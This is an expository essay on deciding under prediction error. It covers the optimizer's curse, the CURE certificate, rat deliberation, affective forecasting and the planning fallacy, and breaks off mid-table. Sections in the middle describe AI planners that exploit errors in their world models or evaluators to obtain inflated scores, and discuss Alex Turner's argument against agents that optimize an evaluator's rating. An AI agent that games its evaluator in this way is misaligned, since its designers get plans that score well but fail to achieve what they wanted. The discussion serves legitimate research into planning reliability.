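The 2ε bound requires an ε that holds for every option. An agent usually has only an average error from past cases, and most of those involve the options it usually takes. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, propose a test, called a certificate, that allows for this. For each rival act b, the agent calculates

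certificate = predicted advantage over b − ε̂ × w

Here ε̂ is the model's typical error on past data, counting only errors that differ between acts, and w is a penalty for acts that are rare in the data. If the agent would always take act a in this situation, and acts a and b make up shares p and q of the data, then w is √(1/p + 1/q).

Suppose the traveller's typical error is 1 minute. If she took each road on half her past trips, w is √(2 + 2) = 2, which gives the 2ε of the simple bound, and the certificate for the motorway is 10 − 2 = 8. If she took the back road on only one trip in 200, w is about 14.2 and the certificate is −4.2. It is lower because she could be 14 minutes wrong about a road she rarely drives while adding only about 1 minute to her typical error.

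The agent accepts a decision if the certificate is above −τ for every rival act on which it has enough data, where τ is a loss it is willing to risk. The full technique, called CURE, also uses the certificate to choose a response when a model fails: give rare cases more weight in training, run the model more often or collect new data.

Kim and colleagues tested it on models that generate a video of what would follow each act. They scaled regret so that the best available act scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. In a simulated task of pushing blocks on a table, 22% of decisions passed, with an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the others. Selecting the 22% of decisions with the sharpest videos did worse than selecting 22% at random, with an average regret of 0.49, against 0.26 for the rest.

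Far fewer decisions earned the certificate when nearly all the training clips showed the usual action. The share fell from 37% when a quarter of the clips showed something else to 4% when only one in 200 did.

The test's mathematical guarantee concerns the model's true error and the true make-up of the data, but the agent has only estimates of both. The test also skips rival acts with too little data, so it can't rule out that one of them would have been better. For real videos of a robot, nobody could perform the acts the robot had not taken, so Kim and colleagues used another model to score them, which means the "actual" payoffs in that part of the study were partly simulated.

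### What an agent can check before acting

The easiest check is whether the gap between the two highest scores is more than twice ε̂, the error the agent has seen in similar cases. If it is, the choice is probably safe, although the top score is also the one most likely to be too high. Kim and colleagues call options within 2ε̂ of the top score "contended" and rerun the model only on those.

More computing helps only if the model has enough data behind it. With a moderate amount of data on unusual actions, one of Kim and colleagues' models halved its regret, from 0.39 to 0.18, when it scored 128 candidate acts instead of 16. With very little such data, their standard model stayed at about 0.75. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, find the same limit in a bound for a robot planner. Scoring more candidates reduces the loss from not having tried an act close enough to the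 best one, but the model's error is a separate term that stays the same. (They add that this is a fact about the bound, which does not prove that a real robot could never do better.)

An agent can also consult several models. If they disagree about which option is best, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models that learned from the same data may make the same mistakes. Of the methods that Kim and colleagues compared with CURE, the one that performed closest to it ran ten models and scored each act pessimistically. With moderate data, its regret was 0.236, compared with 0.178 for CURE. A model may also be confident about cases that are missing from its data. When Kim and colleagues could add only a fixed number of new trials, choosing the cases where the model was most uncertain reduced regret to 0.38, and choosing the cases missing from the data reduced it to 0.29.

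For that reason the agent should also check how far an option is from its past experience. The traveller can do this without a model, by counting how often she has driven the back road in weather like today's. If the count is low, her record on the motorway is little evidence for her back-road figure, though the figure may still be right, since she could have got it from a good map.

If an option fails these checks, the agent can keep to its default. Zhu and colleagues prove that if an agent leaves its default only where the predicted advantage exceeds the possible error, it will do at least as well on average as if it had always kept to the default. But this only protects the agent from doing worse than it does now. A traveller who underrates the back road still has to try it to learn how good it is.

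## Why does the option that looks best tend to disappoint?

An agent that takes the option with the highest score is more likely to take one that its model overrates than one that it underrates, even if the model has no general tendency to overrate options. Suppose the traveller compares ten roads, and each of her estimates is as likely to be too good as too bad. The road at the top of her list is usually there partly because it is fast and partly because her estimate is too good. The roads she underrates are mostly further down, so she usually doesn't drive them and find out that they are faster than she expected.

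*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. The paper is about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of each project a firm might undertake and ranks the projects by these estimates. The chosen projects can regularly earn less than the analyst estimated even if he is honest and his estimates for all the projects, including the rejected ones, are right on average. A firm that suspects him of exaggerating may therefore be wrong.

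### Why an unbiased model overrates the winner

As before, S is an option's simulated payoff, E is its expected payoff, c is the option the agent chooses, and b is the best option. Suppose the model is unbiased, so that the error S − E averages zero for each option.

1. The agent chose c for its score, so S(c) ≥ S(b).
2. No option is better than b, so E(c) ≤ E(b).
3. Therefore S(c) − E(c) ≥ S(b) − E(b).
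4. The errors have no influence on which option is best, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the average disappointment, cannot average less than that.

It averages more than zero if the errors sometimes lead the agent to choose an option other than b. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent or to follow any particular distribution.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate is disappointed by 0.85 on average. It is disappointed seven times out of eight, because the highest estimate is below zero only if all three are. Its regret is always zero, since no other option was better.

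The overestimate grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. The second column of this table continues the example. In the last two columns the options really differ, and their true payoffs vary as much as the errors do (both have a variance of 1):

| Number of options | Highest estimate, if all are worth 0 | Highest estimate, if payoffs vary | True payoff of that option |
|---|---|---|---|
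| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

When an agent chooses from a thousand options instead of three, the option it picks falls further short of its score but is also better. With errors of this simple kind, half of a high score comes from luck and the rest from the option's actual payoff, however many options the agent considers.

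### Distance between options and shared errors

The curse is weaker if the options are far apart, because errors then seldom change the choice. Smith and Winkler measured this by simulation, with three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Their program had a mistake in it, which a reader, Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants, brought to their attention, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives new figures. In units of the standard error, some of them are:

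| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment, as first published | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the agent picks the best option nearly three-quarters of the time but still overrates its choice by more than half a standard error. This overestimate is more than twice the one in the original paper.

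Errors that all the options share do not produce the curse. When the traveller was 30 minutes too optimistic about both roads, the error could not affect which one she took. If the errors of any two options have a correlation of r, one can treat each error as the sum of a shared part and a separate part. Only the separate part, whose standard error is √(1 − r), affects the choice. For the three worthless options, the average disappointment is therefore 0.85 × √(1 − r), which is 0.60 if r is 0.5 and 0.27 if r is 0.9. The shared part can still make the agent's estimates badly wrong on a given occasion, but in an unbiased model it is as likely to make them too low as too high.

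Averaging over many situations does not remove the optimizer's curse. In *The optimizer's curse*, a blog post of July 2026, the statistician Andrew Gelman considers a decision tree in which chance determines the agent's situation and the agent then chooses between two options. If the agent values each situation at the higher of its two estimates, that value is too high on average in every situation, so the average over all situations is too high as well. For example, if the two options are always equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the whole tree looks 0.56 better than it is.

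Gelman stresses that the agent in such a tree may be making good decisions and only overestimating their payoffs. One of his readers compared this to what economists call the winner's curse. When several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the job. Gelman agreed that the mathematics is similar.

An inflated estimate leads to bad decisions when the agent compares its highest-rated option with something whose value it knows. Suppose the agent with three worthless options can take a guaranteed 0.5 instead. Its highest estimate is above 0.5 about two times in three, and each time it turns down the 0.5 for an option worth 0.

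### Disciplined scepticism

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting every estimate before comparing them. Suppose a diner is choosing between two restaurants in a town where dinners have an average payoff of 5 with a variance of 4. This is her prior, or what she believes about a restaurant before reading any reviews. Restaurant A has one review, which rates it at 12. Restaurant B has sixteen reviews, which average 9. A single review has an error variance of 16, so if the reviewers err independently, the average of B's reviews has an error variance of 16/16 = 1.

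On the raw figures A is better. To adjust them, the diner moves each estimate part of the way back to the prior mean:

adjusted payoff = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

where w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

For the two restaurants this gives

A: w = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so the adjusted payoff is 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.4

B: w = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the adjusted payoff is 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2

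The order reverses. A single review would have to be above 21 to put A ahead. A diner who chose A because of its score of 12 would be disappointed by 12 − 6.4 = 5.6 on average, and her regret would be 8.2 − 6.4 = 1.8.

The adjustment removes the curse because 6.4 is the average payoff of all the restaurants in town that would get a 12 from a single reviewer. The diner chooses by the reviews alone, and each adjusted figure is the average payoff of restaurants with the same reviews. So the restaurant she picks is no more likely to fall short of its figure than any other. The formula assumes that payoffs and errors are normally distributed.

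The order stays the same if all the options have the same prior and equally reliable estimates, because w is then the same for all of them. If B also had only one review, its 9 would become 5.8, and A would still be ahead at 6.4. Even then, the adjustment could change the diner's decision. If she knows that a meal at home is worth 7 to her, she would go out to eat based on the raw figures but stay at home based on the adjusted ones.

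Adjusting estimates with a wrong prior can be worse than not adjusting them at all. Suppose restaurants in this town are really worth 10 on average, not 5. The correct figures are then 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 10.4 for A and 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 for B. A diner who never adjusts her estimates goes to A, while one who adjusts them with a prior mean of 5 goes to B, which is worth 1.2 less on average. She would choose A if her prior mean were above 8. Even with a prior mean of 5, she should choose A if restaurants vary so much that the prior variance is above 19, because an estimate of 12 is then less surprising and more likely to be accurate.

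An agent can often estimate the prior from the options themselves. Suppose the diner looks up a hundred restaurants with one review each and finds that their ratings have a variance of 20. If she knows that the reviewers' errors account for 16 of it, the restaurants' true payoffs must have a variance of about 4. Statisticians call this approach hierarchical Bayes. In a 2007 paper, Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu tested it and another technique, the parametric bootstrap, in simulations of decision trees. To use the bootstrap, the agent treats its estimates as the true payoffs, adds new random errors to them, picks the highest result and records how far it exceeds that option's original estimate. After many repetitions, the agent knows roughly how much to subtract from its highest original estimate. Neither technique is much use to someone who has only two restaurants to compare and no records.

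### Searching for favourable errors

The diner chose from a fixed list, and the errors in her estimates had nothing to do with how the restaurants got onto it. A planner usually makes up its own options. Suppose a map of ten thousand roads has a single mistake, a bridge that doesn't exist. A driver who uses the map to compare two or three familiar routes will probably never come across the mistake. A program that searches every possible route will send her to the bridge whenever the bridge looks like a short cut. The map's average accuracy is the same in both cases, but the search makes its one mistake far more likely to affect the choice of route.

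Many planners also change their options to improve the score. A gradient planner works out how a small change in each action would affect the predicted result, changes all the actions slightly in the favourable direction, and repeats this many times. *CriticJEPA* (2026) explains the danger with a simple equation, in which cost is a payoff with the sign reversed:

predicted cost = true cost − optimism

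A change to a plan can raise its predicted payoff because it raises the actual payoff or because it shifts the model's error in the plan's favor. The planner compares plans only by predicted payoff, so it favors both kinds of change.

Errors that a search turns up are also harder to adjust for. The diner knew how erratic a single review was, but a planner may know only its typical error on ordinary plans. A long search can end at a plan unlike anything in the planner's data, where the error may be many times larger. If the planner applies the usual w there, it will trust the score far too much.

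*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that an opening for this kind of search almost always exists. In the paper's definition, a model is exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks in the wrong order. One might hope for a model that is merely vague, treating some policies as equally good when they are not, but never getting a pair the wrong way round. The paper shows that there is no such model if the agent can vary its policy continuously, for instance by choosing the motorway with any probability between 0 and 1. (The theorem sets aside the case where every policy has the same payoff, either in the model or in the world.)

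The proof treats policies as points on a landscape whose height is the payoff, with one landscape for the model and another for the world. If the steepest way up differs between them at some point, even slightly, then a step in some direction goes up on one landscape and down on the other, so the model ranks the policies at the two ends of that step in the wrong order. If the steepest way up is the same at every point, all policies have the same order on both landscapes. The theorem still holds when only policies close to the best are considered, or only policies that leave very little to chance.

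This result is weaker than the title suggests. The model may have only one pair of policies in the wrong order, with almost no difference between them, and the theorem doesn't imply that a planner will find that pair. The paper therefore also gives conditions for a larger disagreement, in which one policy is better by more than ε in the model and the other is better by more than ε in the world. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the model never misplaces more than 1% of the probability of what happens next. Then a disagreement larger than ε = 1 is impossible as long as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent cares about, is at most 11. With a quarter of the model error, this limit rises to 21 steps. So the danger increases with how far ahead an agent plans, as it does in the bounds on regret.

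### Planners that fooled themselves

Several experiments in 2026 compared what planners predicted with what happened. Most of the planners, like those Min and colleagues studied, pick the plan whose predicted end state is closest to a goal.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, tried a very small search. They took a recorded step in which an action led from one scene to another, and treated the second scene as the goal. No other action could get closer to the goal, because the recorded action had produced that exact scene. But they found nearby actions that the model scored as closer. When they carried these out in a simulator from the same starting point, the result was farther from the goal. They saw this in all four of their environments.

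Wang and colleagues then penalised the model during training whenever such nearby actions scored better on average than the recorded ones. Planning success rose in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. They evaluated only one trained model in each case, so luck in training may explain some of the smaller gains.

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, followed a planner as it searched for a way to push a T-shaped block into place. The model gave an expert's actions a predicted cost of 4.75. The planner found actions with a lower predicted cost, 4.40, but the largest of these was 2.32 times the expert's largest. This one example is evidence that the search went outside the range of the expert's actions, but it doesn't include where the block ended up, so we can't tell whether the plan failed.

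Pham and Bera's planner searches with gradients, uses a second network to check whether the predicted end state matches the goal, and forces the final actions into the allowed range. It succeeded in 94.8% of trials on four tasks, against 77.5% for the usual sampling planner with the same model. In a smaller set of trials, it reached 96.5% with the check and 91.0% without it, while the sampling planner reached 77.0%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from other changes, such as starting the search from a plan learned from experts. A gradient search on the original score did better than sampling when it had a good starting point.

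*CriticJEPA* gives the clearest sign of exploitation. It measured a gradient planner's optimism at 720 points where the planner made a new plan, taking up to 90 steps to improve each one. Over those steps, the predicted error kept falling, but the optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7. The later steps mainly lowered the predicted error and did little to improve the actual result.

### When more search helps

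A longer search can also make a planner succeed much more often. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), a planner that made a single plan for the block task succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with a small search and 67.4% with a wide one, although the score was the same in both cases. After a wide search, the planner's choice among the final candidates made little difference.

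These results are compatible with *CriticJEPA*'s equation. Early in a search, most candidates are poor, and the differences between them are large compared with the model's errors, so a better score usually means a better plan. Later, the remaining candidates are nearly equal, and the errors have more effect on which one scores highest. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports something similar for a planner that learned to improve its plans by practising in a model. Up to eight rounds of improvement helped, but further rounds made no noticeable difference. The paper warns that this planner can exploit the model's errors, and that further fine-tuning reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

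Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, connect the late stage of a search with the optimizer's curse. If L candidates are nearly tied and the errors in their scores are independent, with standard error σ, the top score overstates that candidate's true value by an amount that grows roughly in proportion to σ√(2 log L). They took 128 candidates from the end of a planner's search and carried out every one in a simulator. As the planner was given more of these candidates to choose from, its choices kept improving when it selected by true outcomes, but the improvement levelled off when it selected by the model's predictions.

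They then had three separately trained models score the candidates together, penalizing candidates on which the models disagreed. On the block task this raised success to 92.0%, compared with 89.3% for a single model that examined three times as many candidates. Both methods used the same amount of extra computing, so the gain came from using different models. The gain was modest elsewhere, averaging 0.5 points over nine planned comparisons. Averaging several models removes only the errors they do not share, so if all three contain the false bridge, the route finder will still use it. Lu and colleagues estimate that models trained the same way from different random starting points shared at least 72% of the errors that affected the choice.

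### Two units of optimism

One experiment found much optimism but no sign that gradient search caused it. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026), a simulated robot had to drive to a series of goals without touching any hazards. Its model came from recorded data, and the robot could not practise. Two of the planners drew random action sequences, at least 65,536 in each of six rounds in the main comparison. A third used gradients to improve a plan from a small random search, and a fourth used gradients without the random search.

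Younger compared each planner's predicted return with the return the robot then received. Every planner overestimated the return by about 2 units. The average overestimate was between 2.05 and 2.19 with ten-step plans and between 2.41 and 2.56 with thirty-step plans. The gradient planner that started from a random search was within the range of the sampling planners at ten and twenty steps. At thirty steps its overestimate was 0.02 above theirs, which is too little to count as a difference. The gradient planner without the random search was the most optimistic at twenty and thirty steps, but not at ten.

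Younger names another cause for the planners' optimism. Each plan's predicted return includes an estimate of the return after its last step. This estimate was trained with a method that penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, so it leans towards the better results in the data. All the planners used it, so much of the 2 units of optimism could have been present before any of them began to search.

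The experiment counts against the idea that gradient planners always do worse than sampling planners. But the robot had only two controls, which suits sampling, and each setting had only one trained model. With more controls, a gradient planner would have many more directions in which to find favourable errors. The experiment also does not measure the size of the optimizer's curse. The planners may still have exploited the model's errors, because sampling hundreds of thousands of sequences and keeping the best is a thorough search.

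### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks nobody should build a very capable agent to search for the plan that an evaluator rates highest. Suppose the agent's designers want diamonds. They train an evaluator to estimate, as a clever person would, how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they build a planner whose only goal is a high rating. Turner objects that this is the wrong goal, because a plan that got a high rating but produced no diamonds would meet it just as well.

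When the evaluator is wrong, the plan it rates highest may not be the best one. If a useless plan would get a higher rating than the best plan, perhaps because its description is so confusing that the evaluator's estimate becomes absurd, a complete search will choose the useless plan. To prevent this, the designers would need an evaluator that never seriously overrates any plan the planner can find. A better planner can find more plans, so the evaluator must be reliable over a larger set.

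Turner would prefer an agent that wants the diamonds themselves and uses its estimates to get them. Such an agent has no reason to look for plans that would mislead it, and it has a reason to check any estimate it suspects is too high. Similarly, someone who wants a million dollars does not try to convince himself that he already has it.

One critic replied that an agent may have to search against a learned estimate. If it has nobody to copy and cannot practise extensively, it has no true measure of success to learn from and must plan with its model. The critic added that Go programs optimise directly and still do what their makers want. But Go is a favourable example, because a Go program, unlike the robot in Younger's experiment, knows the rules exactly and can test its evaluations by playing the game to the end.

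Another participant in the debate accepted that wanting diamonds differs from wanting a high rating, but denied that planning with an evaluator makes an agent want the rating. An agent can rate a plan by how many dollars it expects the plan to bring. A plan to fool itself brings no dollars, so it gets a low rating. On this view, the agent needs correct evaluations, not an unusual kind of goal. Turner's supporters can answer that an agent that considers only a handful of sensible plans needs far fewer correct evaluations than one that searches all plans. A designer could impose that limit from outside, but then safety depends on somebody maintaining it, and the agent has no wish to keep it.

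Turner seems right that an agent should not treat its evaluator's rating as the goal, but an agent can choose an overrated plan without wanting a high rating. The route finder was built to find fast routes, yet it finds routes over bridges that don't exist because its search is thorough and its map is wrong. An agent that wants diamonds can make the same mistake unless it also becomes suspicious when an unfamiliar plan gets a surprisingly high score. A driver who sees a route twenty minutes faster than any she knows, over a bridge she has never heard of, can check whether the bridge exists before she sets off.

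## How well do animals and people foresee the results of their choices?

A planner stores its simulated payoffs as numbers, so a researcher can print them and compare them with what happens. Rats can't report what they expect, so neuroscientists have had to look for signs of it in their behaviour and the firing of their brain cells. People can fill in a questionnaire, although the answer depends a good deal on what the questionnaire asks.

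### A rat at a junction

In the 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman gave rats a choice between two rooms. As *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes the experiment, there was a reward behind the black door and nothing behind the white one. While the rats were learning this, they often stopped and turned their heads from one door to the other before they chose. Tolman called this vicarious trial and error, because he thought the rat was trying out each option in its head. According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, he described three phases. At first the rats choose at random and don't look back and forth. Then they look back and forth often, and their choices improve. Once they choose correctly nearly every time, they stop looking back and forth.

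An agent that compared simulated payoffs would behave in much this way, because it could not compare them before it knew anything about the rooms and would not need to once a simple rule gave the right answer. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* lists other situations that prompt the behaviour, such as when the reward has moved, the evidence conflicts, or the outcomes differ only slightly. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, people moving through a virtual world also paused longer and turned farther when an offer was barely worth taking or just short of it.

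The behaviour also fades with repetition. In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, rats ran many laps of a maze, and at the first junction they looked back and forth significantly more on eight of the first ten laps than they did after the fiftieth. (The abstract originally had it increasing with repeated choices, a slip that Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Corrigendum*, put right.)

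Head-turning is weak evidence by itself. Tolman's rats needed to see the colours of the doors, so they may just have been looking at them. Recordings from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, are harder to explain this way. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place, so the pattern of firing usually reveals where a rat is. Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded these cells in rats that had paused at a junction. Cells for places farther on fired in sequence, as if the rat were running ahead along each path. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, call such sequences prospective sweeps.

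A sweep resembles the first part of McCarthy's account of choice, in which an agent works out where each action leads. It is less clear whether the rat also compares the results. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* reports recordings from six rats in a maze where two of the four routes ended at the same goal. The cells fired differently on those two routes, so their activity reflected the rat's route rather than its destination. A route has no payoff until something assigns a value to what is at its end. Other brain areas may do this, such as the ventral striatum, which is associated with reward and also seems to be involved when rats hesitate.

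The sweeps may also play no part in the decision. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, researchers could predict which side a rat would take from its brain activity while it was still on the stretch both routes shared. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, most of the cells that were active before a rat left its start box represented paths it took on the way out. But activity that predicts a choice may be part of the deliberation or the result of a decision the rat has already made. Bett and colleagues tried a more direct test and found that rats with a damaged hippocampus chose less accurately than others in a task where the reward kept moving. This shows that the hippocampus matters for such choices, but not that the sweeps do, because the damage would also affect a rat's memory for places.

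McCarthy's view that no animals consider the consequences of alternative actions now looks too strong. He wrote that this was so as far as he could see, and he knew that others made an exception for apes. A rat that stops pressing a lever when it no longer wants the reward is using some knowledge of what the lever produces, and the sweeps suggest how a rat might use such knowledge about places. However, the rats in the sweep experiments had already been down both paths, so the results give no reason to think that a rat can evaluate an act unlike anything it has done.

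Gilbert and Wilson (2007), in *Prospection*, put the difference between people and other animals at this point. They hold that all animals can predict how pleasant or unpleasant a familiar event will be, and that people can also do so for events they have never experienced, by simulating them. ("All animals" is generous, since it includes sponges.)

### Predicted and reported happiness

In Gilbert and Wilson's account, a person predicts how she will feel about an event by imagining it and noticing how she feels now. Psychologists call this prediction an affective forecast. If she wants her choice to make her happy, the forecast is her simulated payoff. According to *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, people are usually right about whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they tend to overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

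The best-known example is about tenure, the permanent post that a university grants or refuses to a junior professor. For *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) wrote to current and former assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin. Those who gave complete answers included 33 who had not yet had a decision, 47 who had got tenure within the last ten years and 20 who had been denied it. All of them rated their general happiness from 1 to 7, and those still without a decision also predicted how happy they would be after either result.

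| | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| No tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| No tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 |

For the first five years, the professors expected too much happiness from success and too much unhappiness from failure. Their forecasts for the later years were about right. (Part of the shortfall after success may be the optimizer's curse, since people who overrate an academic career are more likely to choose one.)

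The study is famous for the second row, which is based on seven people. One group of professors made the predictions and another reported the results. Gilbert and colleagues point out that those who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it, in which case those who failed would be the ones who minded least.

Researchers followed one group of people through an event none of them could control, the 1994 election for governor of Texas. They asked 57 voters how happy they would be in a month if their candidate won or lost, and later reached 25 of them by telephone. Supporters of the loser, Ann Richards, had predicted a happiness rating of 4.07 if she lost, but reported 5.33. They had also come to think better of the winner, George W. Bush, who had not yet taken office. Bush's supporters were about as happy as they had expected to be.

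A larger survey of students gave a similar result. The 194 who had never been through a breakup predicted that their happiness would be 3.89 two months after one. The 36 whose relationship had ended within the last two months reported 5.42, slightly above the current happiness of those who made the prediction. But students without a partner correctly predicted how happy they would be in a relationship.

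In these three studies, people overestimated the effect of bad events much more than the effect of good ones. Gilbert and colleagues attribute this to the "psychological immune system", their term for the excuses and reinterpretations people use to feel better after a setback. People don't foresee its effect because it works best when they don't notice it. In later experiments, the researchers compared setbacks that were easy to explain away with ones that weren't. For example, some students received an unflattering personality assessment from a computer program and others from a team of skilled clinicians. People didn't foresee that they would recover more easily from the setbacks they could easily explain away.

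In the tenure study, the predicted gap in happiness between success and failure in the first five years was 2.48 points, and the reported gap was 0.53. Both gaps favor success, so the exaggeration matters mainly when a professor has to decide what to give up for tenure. Suppose that working every weekend would raise her chance of tenure from 50% to 75%, but would lower her happiness by 0.3 points over the same number of years. She expects the work to add 0.25 × 2.48 = 0.62 points, which is more than 0.3, so she does it. If the reported gap is the true one, the work adds only 0.25 × 0.53 = 0.13 points, and her regret is 0.3 − 0.13 = 0.17.

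Errors about how long a feeling lasts can also reverse the order of two options. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), a review, reports that intense feelings can fade faster than mild ones. For example, someone may be choosing between two flats. In the first, she would begin with a quarrel with the landlord that lowers her happiness by 3 points for two weeks. In the second, a faint hum from the boiler would lower it by half a point for fifty weeks. She would lose 6 point-weeks of happiness in the first flat and 25 in the second, but if she assumes that both feelings would last equally long, she will choose the second.

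The review also lists the opposite error, in which people expect their future feelings to be weaker than their present ones. So making forecasts less extreme won't correct all of them.

### What an imagined scene leaves out

Gilbert and Wilson trace these errors to four defects in the scenes people imagine. One is that the scenes are unrepresentative, because people remember unusual cases best. When the traveller imagines a motorway jam, she may think of the night she spent three hours in the snow, although most jams delay her by 40 minutes.

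Imagined scenes also include only the essentials. Someone imagining a holiday abroad pictures a beach but probably not the queue at passport control. Since a holiday abroad involves more queues than a week at home, leaving them out biases the choice towards going abroad.

People also imagine only the early part of an event. Someone who imagines failing to get tenure thinks of the day the letter arrives, not an ordinary day three years later. Feelings are usually strongest at the beginning, so the forecast is too extreme. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people correct for the passage of time, but not enough.

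Finally, people imagine an event out of context. A shopper who has just had lunch may buy too little for dinner because she judges the food by her present appetite. People also overlook what else will occupy them after the event. The professor who fails to get tenure will have friends, meals and perhaps a new job to think about, but she doesn't picture these when she imagines the failure.

More effort doesn't reliably correct the defects, since a person can add detail to an unrepresentative scene without making it more typical. In a summary of their research on Grantome, a database of research grants, the psychologists behind this work call attempts to improve people's simulations disappointing. However, Walsh and Ayton (2009) report that exercises that drew people's attention to how they would adapt reduced their errors about life in poor health.

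### Did the questions cause the error?

The psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the apparent error in people's predictions of their feelings comes from how researchers word their questions. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* (2021) gives an example. Before an election, a researcher asks people how happy they will feel about Barack Obama becoming president, and afterwards asks how they feel, without mentioning Obama. People have then predicted their feelings about an event but reported their general mood, so a difference between the two answers need not mean the prediction was wrong. According to Levine and her colleagues, people can accurately predict their feelings about events.

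In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) defended the original finding that people overestimate how strong or lasting their feelings will be, which they call the "impact bias". Gilbert and colleagues had already answered a version of the objection in 1998. They had asked people to predict their happiness *in general*, rather than their feelings when somebody mentioned the event. If people forget that they will mostly be thinking about other things, they are mispredicting the future, and the questionnaire did not cause the error. In their laboratory experiments, they also had people report their feelings within minutes of the setback, when nobody could have forgotten it.

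This is a good answer if people understood the question as the researchers meant it. Levine's side can reply that a person who has just read about an election will naturally take a question about her happiness to be about the election. Suppose she will feel 2 points worse whenever she thinks about the result, and will think about it a tenth of the time. Her average happiness will then fall by 0.2 points. If she answers "2 points worse", she correctly predicts how she will feel when she thinks about the election, but her answer is ten times the fall in her average happiness over the month.

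Which of these figures she would use matters when she has to make a choice. If she is considering moving abroad to escape the new government, she should use the 0.2. If she uses the 2, she will overrate the move, even though the 2 is an accurate forecast of something. A questionnaire about elections can't show which figure she would use, because respondents don't have to choose anything.

Later studies also found exaggerated forecasts. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (2023) found that people expected virtual reality scenes to provoke stronger feelings than they did. People predicted their arousal more accurately for events that were more common in everyday life. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* (2024) found that gamblers overestimated the effect of both gains and losses. Happier Lives Institute's 2025 review still lists errors about the intensity and duration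 of feelings among the known biases. But *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, which includes a meta-analysis of such studies, describes the status of the impact bias as debated. The exaggeration seems real in some settings, but its usual size is uncertain.

### How long will it take?

Forecasts of time are easier to check because everyone measures days the same way. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students nearing the end of their honours theses when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished within the next two semesters had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case dates.

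Everyday tasks also took longer than people expected. Students expected to finish pieces of schoolwork in 5.8 days but took 10.7, and they expected to finish jobs such as mending a bicycle in 5.0 days but took 9.2. On average they were 74% sure they would finish the schoolwork by the time they predicted, but they finished only 37% of it by then.

The thesis forecasts were still informative, because students who predicted a longer time generally took longer, with a correlation of 0.77. A student who underestimates every topic equally can still pick the quickest one, but she will be in trouble if she has accepted a job that starts in 40 days.

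The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in 1979. People who make it know that similar projects have usually run late, yet they expect their current one to finish on time. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished predicting a finishing time by working through the steps of the particular task (the inside view) from predicting it by looking at how long similar tasks took (the outside view).

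Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while making their predictions, and found that they took the inside view almost exclusively. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the task, 3% were about what might go wrong and 7% were about past experience. People also tend to attribute their past delays to causes that won't recur. An academic who did no work last weekend may blame a visit from his in-laws, and expect to finish everything this weekend because they are away.

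*Planning Fallacy* recommends a purely outside view, which means asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever seems special about this one. Buehler and colleagues tested a milder version with 123 students, who had a week or two to complete a computer exercise. Before predicting when they would finish, some students recalled how they had done on earlier assignments. Others also had to describe how they might finish this exercise as close to the deadline as usual.

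| | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
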